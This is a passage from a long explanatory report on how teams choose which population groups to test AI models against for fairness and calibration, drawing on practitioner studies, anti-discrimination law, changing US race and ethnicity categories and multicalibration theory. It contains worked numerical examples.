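Madaio and colleagues argue that all four criteria can make existing inequalities worse. For example, AI systems do not usually serve speakers of British English badly. A participant from the fraud detection team said that if an organisation talks only about business performance, the project will favour the groups that matter most to the business. Another participant worried that if speakers of a low-tier language got a productivity feature two years late, the gap between them and English speakers would widen.

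The study covers few teams, most of them working on language products, and records how they planned their evaluations, not what they tested. But it shows that more information about the groups would not be enough. A team may know exactly which groups are at risk and still choose others because of a deadline or a sales target.

Some participants wanted the company to decide for them. One, who described the possible factors as "almost like an infinite list", asked for a company-wide list that each team could adapt to its product. Madaio and colleagues suspect that such requests came partly from a wish to hand over responsibility. A central list would save teams from repeating the same work and make it harder for them to drop a group quietly. But the essay-scoring team would not learn about native speakers from the list unless the people who wrote it knew about essay scoring.

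Outsiders could also draw up the list. Barocas and colleagues point out that independent evaluators may have more credibility and notice problems that developers miss, but often have fewer resources and can see only the system's outputs. The people in a group may also object to the evaluation, since a dataset that records who belongs to the group can be used against them. A list of gay users would be dangerous in a country that prosecutes homosexuality, even if the company compiled it to check that its model treated them fairly.

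In the moderation company, policy staff write the rules on abuse, lawyers know which attributes the law protects, local managers know which conflicts are producing abuse, and the sales department wants the largest markets first. The engineers have to turn all this into membership rules. If the Indian office asks for caste and the lawyers advise against recording it, the engineers can't settle the disagreement from the data.

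### More recent evidence

Newer studies give little sign that the problem has been solved. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners whose projects spanned 23 countries. The interviews covered fairness requirements in general, so they address the choice of groups only indirectly. The paper finds that practitioners still make most decisions about fairness, with little direction from leadership. Nine participants said technical staff and domain experts interpreted the requirements, while only four mentioned managers or other leaders. Ten said their organisation kept no official record of the requirements, which would make it hard for a new engineer to learn which groups a team had chosen or why.

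The participants' examples suggest that they chose groups case by case. One tested a chatbot by comparing its answers for Christians and Muslims. Another met with the finance department to agree on which features might introduce bias. A third, in Ecuador, found that a system trained on American data often failed to recognise Black people there, so including Black people in the dataset did not guarantee good results for Black Ecuadorians.

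For many participants, fairness was such a low priority that the question of which groups to protect did not come up. Sixteen of the 26 left fairness out when they weighed performance, usability and deadlines. One explained that fairness had not been a requirement, so there was nothing to trade off.

These results can't show whether practice has improved or worsened since 2019. Boufaied and colleagues left fairness out of their recruitment messages to avoid attracting people who already cared about it, whereas Holstein and colleagues sought out teams with a history of fairness problems. The newer sample would therefore probably look less committed to fairness even if practice hadn't changed. Still, the decision about which features or groups to prioritise recurs in the literature. *I think this is fair* (2025), drawing on earlier studies, also describes AI experts as having to make it.

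In the United States, the law names attributes that lenders must not use to discriminate. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) draws on interviews with 35 people connected with financial services, with separate questions for engineers, lawyers, third parties and regulators. Engineers were asked about techniques and metrics. Lawyers were asked how the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking rules that harm one group more than others, affected their organisation's tests. An engineer at a lender can at least ask a lawyer which attributes the law covers, but the moderation team would have to ask that question in 40 countries.

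## How do laws and official categories define groups, and how do they change?

Teams usually start their list of groups from the attributes that anti-discrimination laws name, although these laws don't require calibration. An engineer who knows that the law covers age still needs a rule for assigning people to age groups. That rule varies between countries, kinds of decision and sometimes courts, and the wording of a law or an official form often determines the boundaries between groups.

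### The same attribute, divided differently

The US Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers who are at least 40. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Act does not protect younger workers whose employer treats older ones better. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers any applicant old enough to sign a contract. Its implementing regulation allows a statistically sound credit-scoring model to use age as a predictor, provided the model doesn't count age against applicants who are 62 or over.

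The EU's 2000 directive on equal treatment in employment has no age threshold, although employers can justify some differences in treatment. Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines an age group as people of a particular age or range of ages. The Act protects under-18s from age discrimination in employment but not in services.

| Law | Membership indicator it suggests |
|---|---|
| US employment law | "Is at least 40" |
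| US credit law | "Is old enough to sign a contract"; "is 62 or over" |
| EU employment directive | Any age or range of ages |
| Equality Act, employment | Any age or range of ages |
| Equality Act, services | Any age or range of ages from 18 up |

A 45-year-old American is in the protected group when applying for a job but not in the specially protected group when applying for a loan. A 25-year-old whom an employer rejects for being too young has no claim under the US federal statute, but may have one in France.

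The American employment rule is the easiest to turn into code because it needs only one comparison. But a model can easily satisfy it while treating some older workers badly. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 applicants aged 40 or over a 0.50 chance of succeeding in a job. Of the 600 who are under 55, 330 would succeed (55%), as would 170 of the 400 who are 55 or over (42.5%). The score matches the success rate for the whole group covered by the statute, but it is too low for the applicants under 55 and too high for the rest.

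American courts disagree about whether such halves can bring their own claims. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), a federal appeals court allowed workers aged 50 and over to argue that layoffs had hit them harder than younger colleagues, including those in their forties. Other appeals courts had rejected claims by such subgroups. A company with offices in several states could therefore need different age groups in different offices under the same federal statute.

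Under European law, the engineer has the opposite problem of too many possible groups. If any range of ages can be a group, there are thousands, and the directive does not rank them.

### Closed and open lists

The Equality Act has a closed list of nine protected characteristics: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has an open list. It prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, colour, language, property, birth, political opinion and several others, so a ground it doesn't mention may still qualify.

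With a closed list, a team at least knows how many characteristics it has to test. British anti-discrimination law does not list language or wealth, so a team following the Act alone would not test whether its essay-scoring software is calibrated for non-native speakers, unless someone argued that language was a proxy for ethnic or national origin. A team following Article 21 would also test language and property, but it could never be sure it had tested every relevant characteristic, because that list is open.

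The contrast is weaker in practice. The Charter binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law. Companies mostly deal with directives, whose lists of protected grounds are closed. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice declined to add obesity to the grounds in the employment directive, though it accepted that obesity could sometimes count as a disability.

A closed list of characteristics still leaves open which groups it covers. Under the Equality Act, race "includes" colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. Parliament told ministers in 2013 to add caste. An appeal tribunal ruled in 2014 that caste could sometimes fall under ethnic origins already, and in 2018 the government announced that it would not add caste to the Act. The content moderation team that hesitates over caste in India would get no firm answer from British law.

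Other characteristics need a judgement about each person. Under the Act, a disability is an impairment with a substantial and long-term effect on someone's ability to do normal daily activities. Long-term generally means that the effect has lasted, or is likely to last, at least 12 months. An engineer can write "is disabled" as a membership indicator, but the data seldom contain a column that matches this definition. A record of disability benefits or a diagnosis would pick out different people.

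The law on combinations of characteristics is also uncertain. The Act has a section on discrimination because of two characteristics together, such as being a Black woman, but no government had brought it into force by 2025, so a claimant had to argue race and sex separately. In the earlier example of 400 loan applicants, the model was calibrated for each of two attributes but wrong by 30 points in every combination.

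### A law that prescribes the groups

New York City went further than most legislators by specifying which groups to test. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Under the city's rules, the auditor must compare results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined.

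The rules take their categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large American employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. The form has two sexes and seven categories of race and ethnicity, including "two or more races". With the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, that makes 23 groups. A typical membership indicator would be "is recorded as female and as Black, not Hispanic". A Black woman who is also Hispanic would be counted as Hispanic and not as Black.

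A fixed list makes audits easier to compare and stops an employer from quietly leaving out an awkward group. But it omits age and disability, so a tool can pass the audit without anyone checking how it treats applicants over 40.

The auditor may also leave a category out of the main comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must then report its size and its selection or scoring rate. A group's share of the data is a poor guide to whether the group is large enough to test. In an audit of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900. If all 1,900 had a score of 0.50 and their true rate was 45%, the error would be more than four times the standard error, which is far too large to attribute to chance.

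The audit wouldn't detect that error anyway, because it doesn't measure calibration. For each group, the auditor finds the share of applicants whom the tool selects, or who score above the median, and divides it by the share in the group with the highest share. This calculation doesn't require knowing which applicants would have done the job well. The employer could still use the list of groups to test calibration if it also had data on outcomes.

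### One question and seven categories

The EEO-1 categories come from a federal standard, Statistical Policy Directive 15. Its history shows that a group can change while its members stay the same. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued the directive in 1977, largely because agencies had new civil rights laws to enforce, and has revised it twice. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) and OMB's notice describe the main differences between the versions.

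| Version | Categories | How a person gets a category |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Four races; Hispanic origin recorded separately | The one that best reflects how the community sees the person |
| 1997 | Five races, after a split between Asians and Pacific Islanders; Hispanic origin still separate | Preferably the person's own answer, with more than one race allowed |
| 2024 | Seven categories in a single question, including Hispanic or Latino and Middle Eastern or North African | Preferably the person's own answer, with as many categories as apply |

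The change of method in the last column matters as much as the change of labels. In 1977, a person's race for federal purposes depended on how other people saw them. Since 1997, it has depended mainly on how they identify themselves, so the same label can cover different people than it did before.

OMB (2024) merged its separate questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity because so many people could not answer them as intended. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million people, either reported no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race". Under the new question, ticking only "Hispanic or Latino" counts as a complete answer.

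OMB also separated people of Middle Eastern or North African origin from the White category. The Census Bureau had tested such a category in 2015. In a discussion published in *Measuring Race in US Economic Statistics* (2022), John Abowd of the Census Bureau explained that the 2020 census lacked the category because adding it required a change to the directive. Federal statistics therefore classified an American of Lebanese descent as White under the first two versions of the directive and as Middle Eastern under the third.

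Someone who ticks several boxes could belong to several groups or to none of them, depending on how an agency tabulates the answers. OMB describes three approaches. Take a person who ticks both White and Black:

- In the first, the person counts in both categories, so percentages add up to more than 100.
- In the second, the person counts in a separate group for that combination, provided the agency reports it.
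- In the third, the person joins everyone else with more than one answer in a single multiracial group.

The third approach can move more than half of the people who identify as American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander out of those categories. OMB tells agencies to use it only alongside one of the others. Only the first approach produces overlapping groups. A model can pass a calibration test under one approach and fail it under another, even when people's answers on the forms are the same.

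Civil rights reports have mostly counted anyone who identifies as Hispanic only as Hispanic, regardless of race. The 2024 version of the directive tells federal agencies to treat all seven categories equally instead. It also covers civil rights reports that private companies send to the government. If the EEO-1 form adopted the new categories and kept a group for people who select more than one, New York's auditors would have to compare 26 groups instead of 23, even though the city had not changed its law.

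Some databases depart from the federal pattern. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) points out that the court records behind ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS use nearly the same categories as the census but list Hispanic as a race. ProPublica's methodological appendix does not discuss how a defendant's race was determined. A researcher who compares "white" defendants in those records with "White" residents in the census may be comparing differently defined groups.

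### Who belongs to the new category

Creating a category doesn't settle who is in it. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian et al., 2026, Pew Research Center) gives two estimates for 2024: 3.1 million people if only reported ancestry counts, and 5.2 million if birthplace, language, family relationships and answers about race count too. The narrower definition leaves out about 40% of the larger group.

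The two definitions already gave different figures in 1980, 0.8 million and 1.2 million. The group has roughly quadrupled since then under either definition, but a team that wants to test its model on this group has to pick one.

Neither estimate measures how many people would tick the box. In the 2015 test, which covered 1.2 million homes, the Census Bureau gave some people a form with the new category and others a form without it. Several organisations later asked OMB to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese in the category. The test results gave little support for that:

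| Group | Chose the new category when it was on the form | Most common answer on that form |
|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 12.6% | White (79.0%) |
| Sudanese | 8.0% | Black or African American (87.2%) |
| Somali | 0.0% | Black or African American (94.2%) |

A membership indicator based on ancestry would put an Armenian American in whichever category the analyst had assigned to Armenia. An indicator based on the person's own answer would usually classify them as White. Both are defensible. Someone concerned with how landlords or police officers treat people might want a third indicator, based on the race others assume a person to be. OMB received comments making that argument for observed race in general.

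Small changes to the form also move people between groups. OMB's advisers recommended adding a note telling people they could report more than one group. Later testing found that the note sharply reduced the number who did, and OMB dropped it. In interviews with Afro-Latino participants, all of whom had identified as both Black and Latino when they signed up, about half ticked only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question. A larger test found no significant drop in estimates of the Afro-Latino population, so the interviews may exaggerate the effect. But they show that a person's earlier answer doesn't always predict the next one.

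### How a new category breaks a calibrated model

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients recorded as White, and its model predicts a 0.20 chance that each will return as an emergency. 2,000 of them do return, so the prediction exactly matches the group's rate of return. The hospital then adopts the 2024 question, and 500 of the patients move to the new category.

| Group | Patients | Returned | Actual rate | Error in the score of 0.20 |
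|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, old definition | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | None |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 500 | 160 | 32% | 12 points too low |
| White, new definition | 9,500 | 1,840 | 19.4% | 0.6 points too high |

The model and the patients' health have not changed, but the Multicalibration Error has risen from zero, when the old White category was the only group, to 6.7, because the error for the 500 patients is 6.7 times what chance would produce. The ratio for the other 9,500 is only 1.5, so a test of the White category alone would still show nothing wrong. The error was already there but was hidden within the old category, much as the difference between old and young was hidden in the average over all patients.

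How serious the model's error looks depends on how the group is defined. If the hospital used a broader definition, and the group grew by the same proportion as the difference between the two Pew estimates, it would have about 840 patients instead of 500. If 20% of the extra 340 patients returned, the return rate for the whole group would be 27.1%, and the model's error would shrink from 12 percentage points to about 7.

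The hospital now has a good deal of work to repeat:

1. Write new membership indicators for both categories, including a rule for patients who tick White as well as Middle Eastern or North African.
2. Change the form and the database, keeping the old codes, and ask existing patients the new question.
3. Match the new answers to outcomes, which for future patients means waiting at least a month to see who returns.
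4. Test both categories again, along with every combination that contains them. If the hospital also groups patients by two sexes and four age bands, and allows each to be left open, that makes 15 groups for each category, or 30 tests.
5. Correct the scores if they fail, then retest the remaining groups, since a correction for one group also changes the scores of people who belong to others.

The second step is unavoidable because old records that read "White" don't distinguish patients of Polish descent from those of Egyptian descent. Jones, Marks and colleagues (2024) explain in *Census Bureau Updates on Race/Ethnicity* that the 1997 standard encouraged agencies to collect more detailed answers but didn't require it. A hospital that stored "Egyptian" could make a reasonable start on dividing its records, although some of those patients might still choose White. A hospital that stored only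 the broad category could only guess from names or birthplaces.

Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025) analyse this problem in general in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*. Research gives the probability of an outcome for people classified one way, P(y|w), but a doctor needs it for people classified another way, P(y|x). Without data that connect the two classifications, even identical labels need not mean the same thing, because a person might answer "White" in a study and something else at a clinic. Venkataramani and colleagues do not treat either answer as the true one, so this problem differs from correcting mistakes in the records.

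Their approach is to work out every rate that is consistent with what is known. Suppose the hospital has only its old records, plus a reliable estimate that 5% of the patients belong in the new category. Let m be the return rate in the new category and s the rate among the remaining White patients. All that the hospital knows is

0.05m + 0.95s = 0.20

The 2,000 patients who returned could include all 500 members of the new category or none of them. So m can be anything from 0% to 100%, and the old records give no information about the rate for the group that the hospital wants to protect. The rate s must lie between 1,500/9,500 (15.8%) and 2,000/9,500 (21.1%), a narrow range because few people left the larger group.

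Limiting how far the rates may differ, as Venkataramani and colleagues suggest, can narrow the range. If the hospital assumes that m and s are within 10 points of each other, m must be between 10.5% and 29.5%. The true rate in the example is 32%, so this range is wrong, even though it looks much more useful. The assumption fails by less than three points, and the hospital could not have discovered this from its old records.

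Venkataramani and colleagues propose solving the problem with better data, collected during a bridging period in which an agency that changes its categories records both the old and the new ones for the same people. To illustrate the method, they collected answers to different race and ethnicity questions from a national sample. AAPOR, the survey researchers' association, also warns in *Understanding the New OMB Race and Ethnicity Standards* (2025) that agencies may need to update databases and bridge old and new data to keep figures comparable over time.

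Bridging takes many people when the new group is small. If the hospital asked both questions of 2,000 patients from the old White category, about 100 would fall into the new one. That would be enough to detect a 12-point error, which would be three times the noise level. But the estimated return rate would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, too wide to set a corrected score with any confidence.

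### Old, new or no categories

By late 2026, American institutions did not know which categories they would eventually have to use. Under the 2024 standard, federal agencies originally had until March 28, 2029 to change their forms. OMB (2025) moved that deadline to September 28, 2029. The deadline for agencies to publish their plans for the change moved from September 2025 to March 2026, and OMB has since extended it to March 28, 2027. Some documents from 2026, including the Congressional Research Service's summary, still list March 2029 as the deadline for the forms.

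The delays came with doubts about whether the standard would survive. Mark Calabria, the government's chief statistician, confirmed in December 2025 that officials were considering not using the new categories, according to Michigan Public (2025). In a notice dated May 11, 2026, the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use them in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest survey, and returned to the 1997 categories. TPM's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) reports that the Bureau had confirmed the plan a month earlier.

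In September 2026, the Census Bureau proposed to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the census. The question has appeared in some form in every census since 1790. The Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the count exists to divide seats in Congress among the states, that it should be "colorblind", and that questions about characteristics such as race could distort it. The proposed rule would also bar a question on sexual orientation and exclude many noncitizens from the count that determines seats.

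Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that critics say the plan endangers data used to draw voting districts and enforce anti-discrimination law. The public had submitted nearly 150,000 comments, most of them opposed, when the comment period closed on November 2, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in November. The Census Bureau must send Congress its list of topics by April 1, 2027 and the exact questions by April 1, 2028. Courts could block the change, Congress could overrule it, and a new president could reverse it in 2029.

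The proposal concerns the census and would not repeal Directive 15, which governs how agencies ask about race but doesn't require them to ask. A hospital or lender could still record race on its own forms, but it would lose a benchmark, since companies often compare their data with census figures to see whether a group is missing. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a coalition opposed to the plan, also notes that nearly every other survey is weighted to match census counts. Without a new count, an estimate like the 5% in the hospital example would rest on older and weaker data.

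Some agencies have already switched to the 2024 question, the American Community Survey is keeping the 1997 one, and the 2030 census may have no such question. A team that combines federal data sets has to check which version each one used. It would be unwise to delete the old codes, since the government may return to them. It would also be unwise to wait for a final decision, since the deadline for changing the forms is almost three years away and has already moved once.

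### When a court redefines a word

The American categories changed through a public process that took years, whereas in Britain a single judgment changed how organisations had to read the word "sex". On April 16, 2025, in *For Women Scotland v The Scottish Ministers*, the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act refer to biological sex.

The case arose from a Scottish law meant to put more women on the boards of public bodies. The Scottish government's guidance counted a trans woman as a woman if she had a gender recognition certificate, which changes a person's legal sex for many purposes. The court held that the certificate does not change a person's sex under the Equality Act.

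Before the ruling, an engineer following that guidance could have defined the group as "has a birth certificate that says female". Afterwards, the indicator became "is biologically female", which a birth certificate doesn't establish for everyone. A column labelled "sex" often doesn't establish it either, because it may contain what a person wrote on a form, what their passport says, or what a clerk assumed, and few databases record which.

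The difference has a tiny effect on a model's overall calibration for women. If 20 people enter or leave a group of 100,000, its outcome rate can move by no more than about 0.02 percentage points. The 20 people are affected most, and averages for men and women will not show whether their scores are wrong. The Equality Act protects trans people under a separate characteristic, gender reassignment, which does not require a certificate or medical treatment, and the ruling left that protection in place. A team that wants to know how its model treats trans people therefore needs to check them as a separate group. That group will usually be small, and its members may have good reasons not to identify themselves.

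The change is also harder to date than in the American case. A revised directive applies from a stated day, but a court that interprets a statute declares what the statute has always meant, so a company can't assume that its old groups were legally correct until April 2025.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official regulator, published an interim update nine days after the judgment, consulted on a new code of practice for services, and sent a draft to ministers in September 2025. Until a new code takes effect, organisations have to apply the judgment to their own forms and records without settled official guidance. A government-commissioned review by the sociologist Alice Sullivan had already recommended in March 2025 that public bodies record sex and gender identity in different fields. With data kept that way, a team could have rebuilt the group under whichever definition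 the court chose.

### Whether anyone has to test

A change in law can also remove a reason to compare groups without redefining them. US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact, which doesn't require intent. To show disparate impact, a claimant normally begins with statistics on how each group fared, so an employer or lender that fears such a claim has a strong incentive to produce those statistics first. If the law prohibits only intentional discrimination, the employer or lender may decide that leaving race out of the model is enough.

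On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to start repealing them. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law then decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed that its credit rules stop recognising such claims. In December, the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules for police forces, courts and other bodies it funds, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed to withdraw its own.

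Supporters of these changes argue that the doctrine pushes organisations to balance results by race, which itself treats people differently because of race. Opponents reply that intent is hard to prove, especially when a model makes the decision, so harmful rules would go unchallenged. Disparate-impact cases usually compare the rates at which groups are hired or approved, and a calibrated model can produce very different rates. But the changes can affect calibration indirectly, because a company that no longer collects results by group can't check calibration by group.

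An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue even if no federal agency helps them. States also have their own rules. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, even unintentionally. So whatever the federal agencies do, a company that hires in Illinois still has reason to keep a list of groups and test how its AI affects them.

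## Why not protect every possible group?

Any list of groups may be incomplete or out of date, but calibrating a model for every conceivable group instead would require a perfect predictor. A team could try to calibrate its model for every group that its recorded attributes can describe, but even a few attributes describe more groups than a team can test with most data sets.

### Counting the groups

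Suppose a hospital records sex (two values), race (seven), age band (five) and disability (two). There are 2 × 7 × 5 × 2 = 140 combinations of all four attributes. If a group may leave any attribute unspecified, each attribute has one more option, and there are 3 × 8 × 6 × 3 = 432 groups. One of these is "everyone", which leaves 431 narrower groups.

With 10,000 patients, the average full combination has 71 patients. If 20% of them return as emergencies, the standard error of the observed rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/71), or about 4.7 percentage points. Calibration also has to hold at each score. If we divide the 71 patients among ten score ranges, each range has about seven patients, and the standard error rises to 15 points.

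Chance errors of this size make corrections risky. Even if every score were right, the worst-looking of the 140 combinations would typically appear to be off by about 13 points. If the scores were wrong by 2 points in each combination and the hospital replaced them with the observed rates, the new scores would typically be wrong by 4.7 points. Broad groups don't have this problem. For 5,000 women, the standard error is only 0.6 points.

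A group can also join several combinations, such as young women without a disability together with old men who have one. The 140 combinations have 2^140 possible unions, about 1.4 × 10^42, so someone can always find one that makes a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose the scores are all correct, and an auditor joins every combination in which more patients returned than the model predicted. This union would contain about half the patients, and their return rate would be about 3.8 points above their scores. In a group of that size chosen beforehand, such a gap would be 6.7 standard errors.

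### Groups that a simple rule can pick out

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues considered a similar auditor, who waits for the outcomes and then presents a group that did better than predicted. The model's developers may have overlooked something about these people, or the people may just have been lucky. The paper proposes holding the model responsible for all groups, and only those groups, that someone could have identified efficiently from the data available at the time of prediction.

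These are the "computationally identifiable" groups of the paper's title. We choose a class of membership rules, such as all combinations of up to four conditions or all small decision trees, and require calibration in every group that a rule in the class picks out. A random selection of patients doesn't qualify, because a rule describing it would be roughly as long as a list of its members. The rules don't have to mention a legally protected attribute. Patients over 65 who live alone and have had two earlier admissions could be a protected group even if nobody had thought of them as one.

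A richer class of groups gives more protection but is harder to search. In the hospital with four attributes, the combinations of up to four conditions are exactly the 431 groups. A hospital with 50 yes-or-no columns has about 3.8 million such combinations.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also require each protected group to make up a minimum share of the population, γ. If γ is 1%, a group needs at least 100 of the 10,000 patients, so the average full combination is too small. A racial category with 150 patients would be protected as a whole, but its men and women would not be protected separately if there were 75 of each. The definition also allows a small fraction of each group to have wrong scores, because some score ranges contain too few of its members to check. The people who lose protection are therefore mostly members of small minorities.

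### The algorithm of 2018

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves this. It works as follows:

1. Choose a tolerance α, a minimum group size γ and a width λ for the score ranges. Start with the base model's scores, or with 0.5 for everyone.
2. Pick a group and a score range, and find the group's members whose scores are in that range. Skip them if they make up less than a fraction αλ of the group.
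3. Compare their average score with their actual outcome rate.
4. If the gap is larger than about α, add it to all their scores, keeping each score between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat until every group passes in every range. Then give everyone in the same range that range's average score.

We can try this on the 1,000 patients from the first section, who all had a score of 0.30. Suppose they attend two clinics:

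| | North clinic | South clinic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 15 of 100 returned (15%) | 135 of 500 (27%) | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| 65 or over | 105 of 300 (35%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) |
| Total | 120 of 400 (30%) | 180 of 600 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

The hospital wants to protect four groups, the two age groups and the two clinics, with a tolerance of 3 points. Both clinics pass at first, since 30% of the patients at each one return. The age groups fail, and correcting them changes the result for the clinics:

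| Group and current score | Patients | Actual rate | New score | Mean squared error after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65, at 0.30 | 600 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.2085 |
| 65 or over, at 0.30 | 400 | 37.5% | 0.375 | 0.2063 |
| North clinic, at 0.25 | 100 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.2053 |
| South clinic, at 0.375 | 100 | 45% | 0.45 | 0.2047 |

Once young and old patients have different scores, the errors at each clinic no longer cancel out. The algorithm then corrects the scores of younger patients at the North clinic, although this combination was not on the list. The algorithm stops after four changes, when the largest remaining gap is 2.5 points.

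The correction procedure always stops because each correction removes at least a fixed amount of squared error, as in the procedure of Roth and colleagues for reconciling two models. Moving the scores of a share b of the patients by δ to match their actual rate lowers the mean squared error by b × δ². The first change in the table lowers it by 0.6 × 0.05² = 0.0015. The tolerance keeps δ from being tiny, and the minimum sizes keep b from being tiny. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of corrections is at most a constant times 1/(α³λγ). This limit doesn't depend on the number of groups, so a longer list takes longer to search but doesn't raise the maximum number of corrections.

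The example treats the observed rates as the true ones. With a real sample, each correction determines which sets of people the algorithm checks next, so it could gradually fit the scores to chance features of the sample. To prevent this, the algorithm has only limited access to the observed rates. It submits its current average for a set of people. If that average is clearly wrong, the algorithm receives an estimate of the rate with random noise added. Otherwise, it receives only confirmation that the average is close enough. The method comes from differential privacy, which limits how much an answer can reveal about any one person in the data.

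### From a list of groups to a class of rules

Checking the groups one at a time takes time proportional to their number, which is easy for 431 groups but infeasible for all small decision trees. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore show how to replace the search with a learning problem. For each patient, we compute an error based on the difference between the outcome and the score, then train a learning algorithm to predict these errors from the patient's features. If the model is miscalibrated for any group in the class, membership in that group is correlated with the errors. A good enough learner will then find a rule that is also correlated with them, and we can use that rule to improve the scores even if it is not in the class.

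No general method avoids this learning problem. The paper also proves that calibrating for a class of rules is as hard as finding such correlations within it, and finding them is probably very slow for some classes.

The hospital now chooses the columns, the kind of rule, the minimum group size and the tolerance, and the algorithm finds the groups. Nobody has to write "is at least 65 and attends the South clinic". The move from naming groups to naming features is therefore already in the 2018 paper.

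### How much data do more groups need?

The original algorithm's guarantee requires a very large sample. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and as 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), so halving the minimum group size γ multiplies it by about 2.8. Several papers from 2026 establish how much data is actually necessary.

They use a different measure of error, ε. For each group, they take the gap between scores and outcomes at each predicted value, weight it by the share of the whole population it affects, and add up the results. ε is the largest total allowed for any group. In the hospital's original model, the total is 0.03 for each of the two age groups.

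If the number of groups is fixed, there is a simple method. Overlapping groups divide the population into cells, like the regions of a Venn diagram, and everyone in a cell belongs to exactly the same groups. As *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* explains, k groups create at most 2^k cells. The hospital can measure the outcome rate in each cell and use it as the score. According to Collina, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, this needs about

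2^k/ε²

people, so with a fixed list, halving the error takes four times as much data.

If the number of groups may grow as the hospital demands more accuracy, the data needed grows as 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error ε takes about eight times as much data. A method that works for a long list of groups needs about 1/ε² people for each score, and it uses about 1/ε different scores because rounding them more coarsely would add too much error.

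Collina and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this data requirement. They construct a population in which the outcome rate rises in about 1/ε small steps of unknown height. With no groups to protect, a model could be calibrated by predicting the average rate for everyone. But a fairly small number of overlapping groups is enough to reveal the error in any model that merges the steps, so a model has to learn the heights of nearly all of them. On the same measure of error, the guarantee for the 2018 algorithm requires data from about 1/ε⁷ people.

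The number of groups itself adds surprisingly little. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, give the combined rate for large enough collections of groups, where |G| is the number of groups:

log|G|/ε² + 1/ε³

The table compares the two formulas at ε = 0.01. Both leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so the figures are useful for comparison but are not actual numbers of patients.

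| Groups to protect | Measuring every cell | Formula for long lists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 overlapping groups | 80,000 (8 cells) | 1.01 million |
| 10 overlapping groups | 10 million (1,024 cells) | 1.02 million |
| The hospital's 431 groups | 1.4 million (140 cells) | 1.06 million |
| 3.8 million combinations from 50 yes-or-no columns | 11 billion billion (2^50 cells) | 1.15 million |
| Every union of cells from the same 50 columns | 11 billion billion (2^50 cells) | 8 billion billion |

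Increasing the number of groups from 431 to 3.8 million raises the requirement by only about 9%. But protecting every union of cells is infeasible, so the class of rules has to be limited.

A team that already has a long list can therefore add groups without needing much more data. But this is partly because ε weights each group's error by the group's share of patients. A group with 1% of the patients can never have a weighted error above 0.01, however wrong its scores are, so a guarantee of ε = 0.01 doesn't protect it at all. To guarantee that the group's error is at most 5 percentage points, ε would have to be 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which would make 1/ε³ 8,000 times as large. If the hospital is worried about one small group, it would do better to collect more outcomes from that group. About 256 patients are enough to estimate a return rate of 20% with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

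The first methods to reach the best rate also drew each person's score partly by chance, so two identical patients could get different scores. Suppose half of all patients always return and half never do. For each patient who always returns, a model gives a score of 2/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 1/3 otherwise. For each patient who never returns, it swaps the two scores. The model is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the patients with a score of 1/3 return, as do two-thirds of those with a score of 2/3. But if we fix one of these two scores for each kind of patient, the calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, avoid this problem by keeping the scores of frequently seen patients close to their observed outcome rates. Their method gives each person a fixed score and needs no more data than the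 random methods, up to logarithmic factors.

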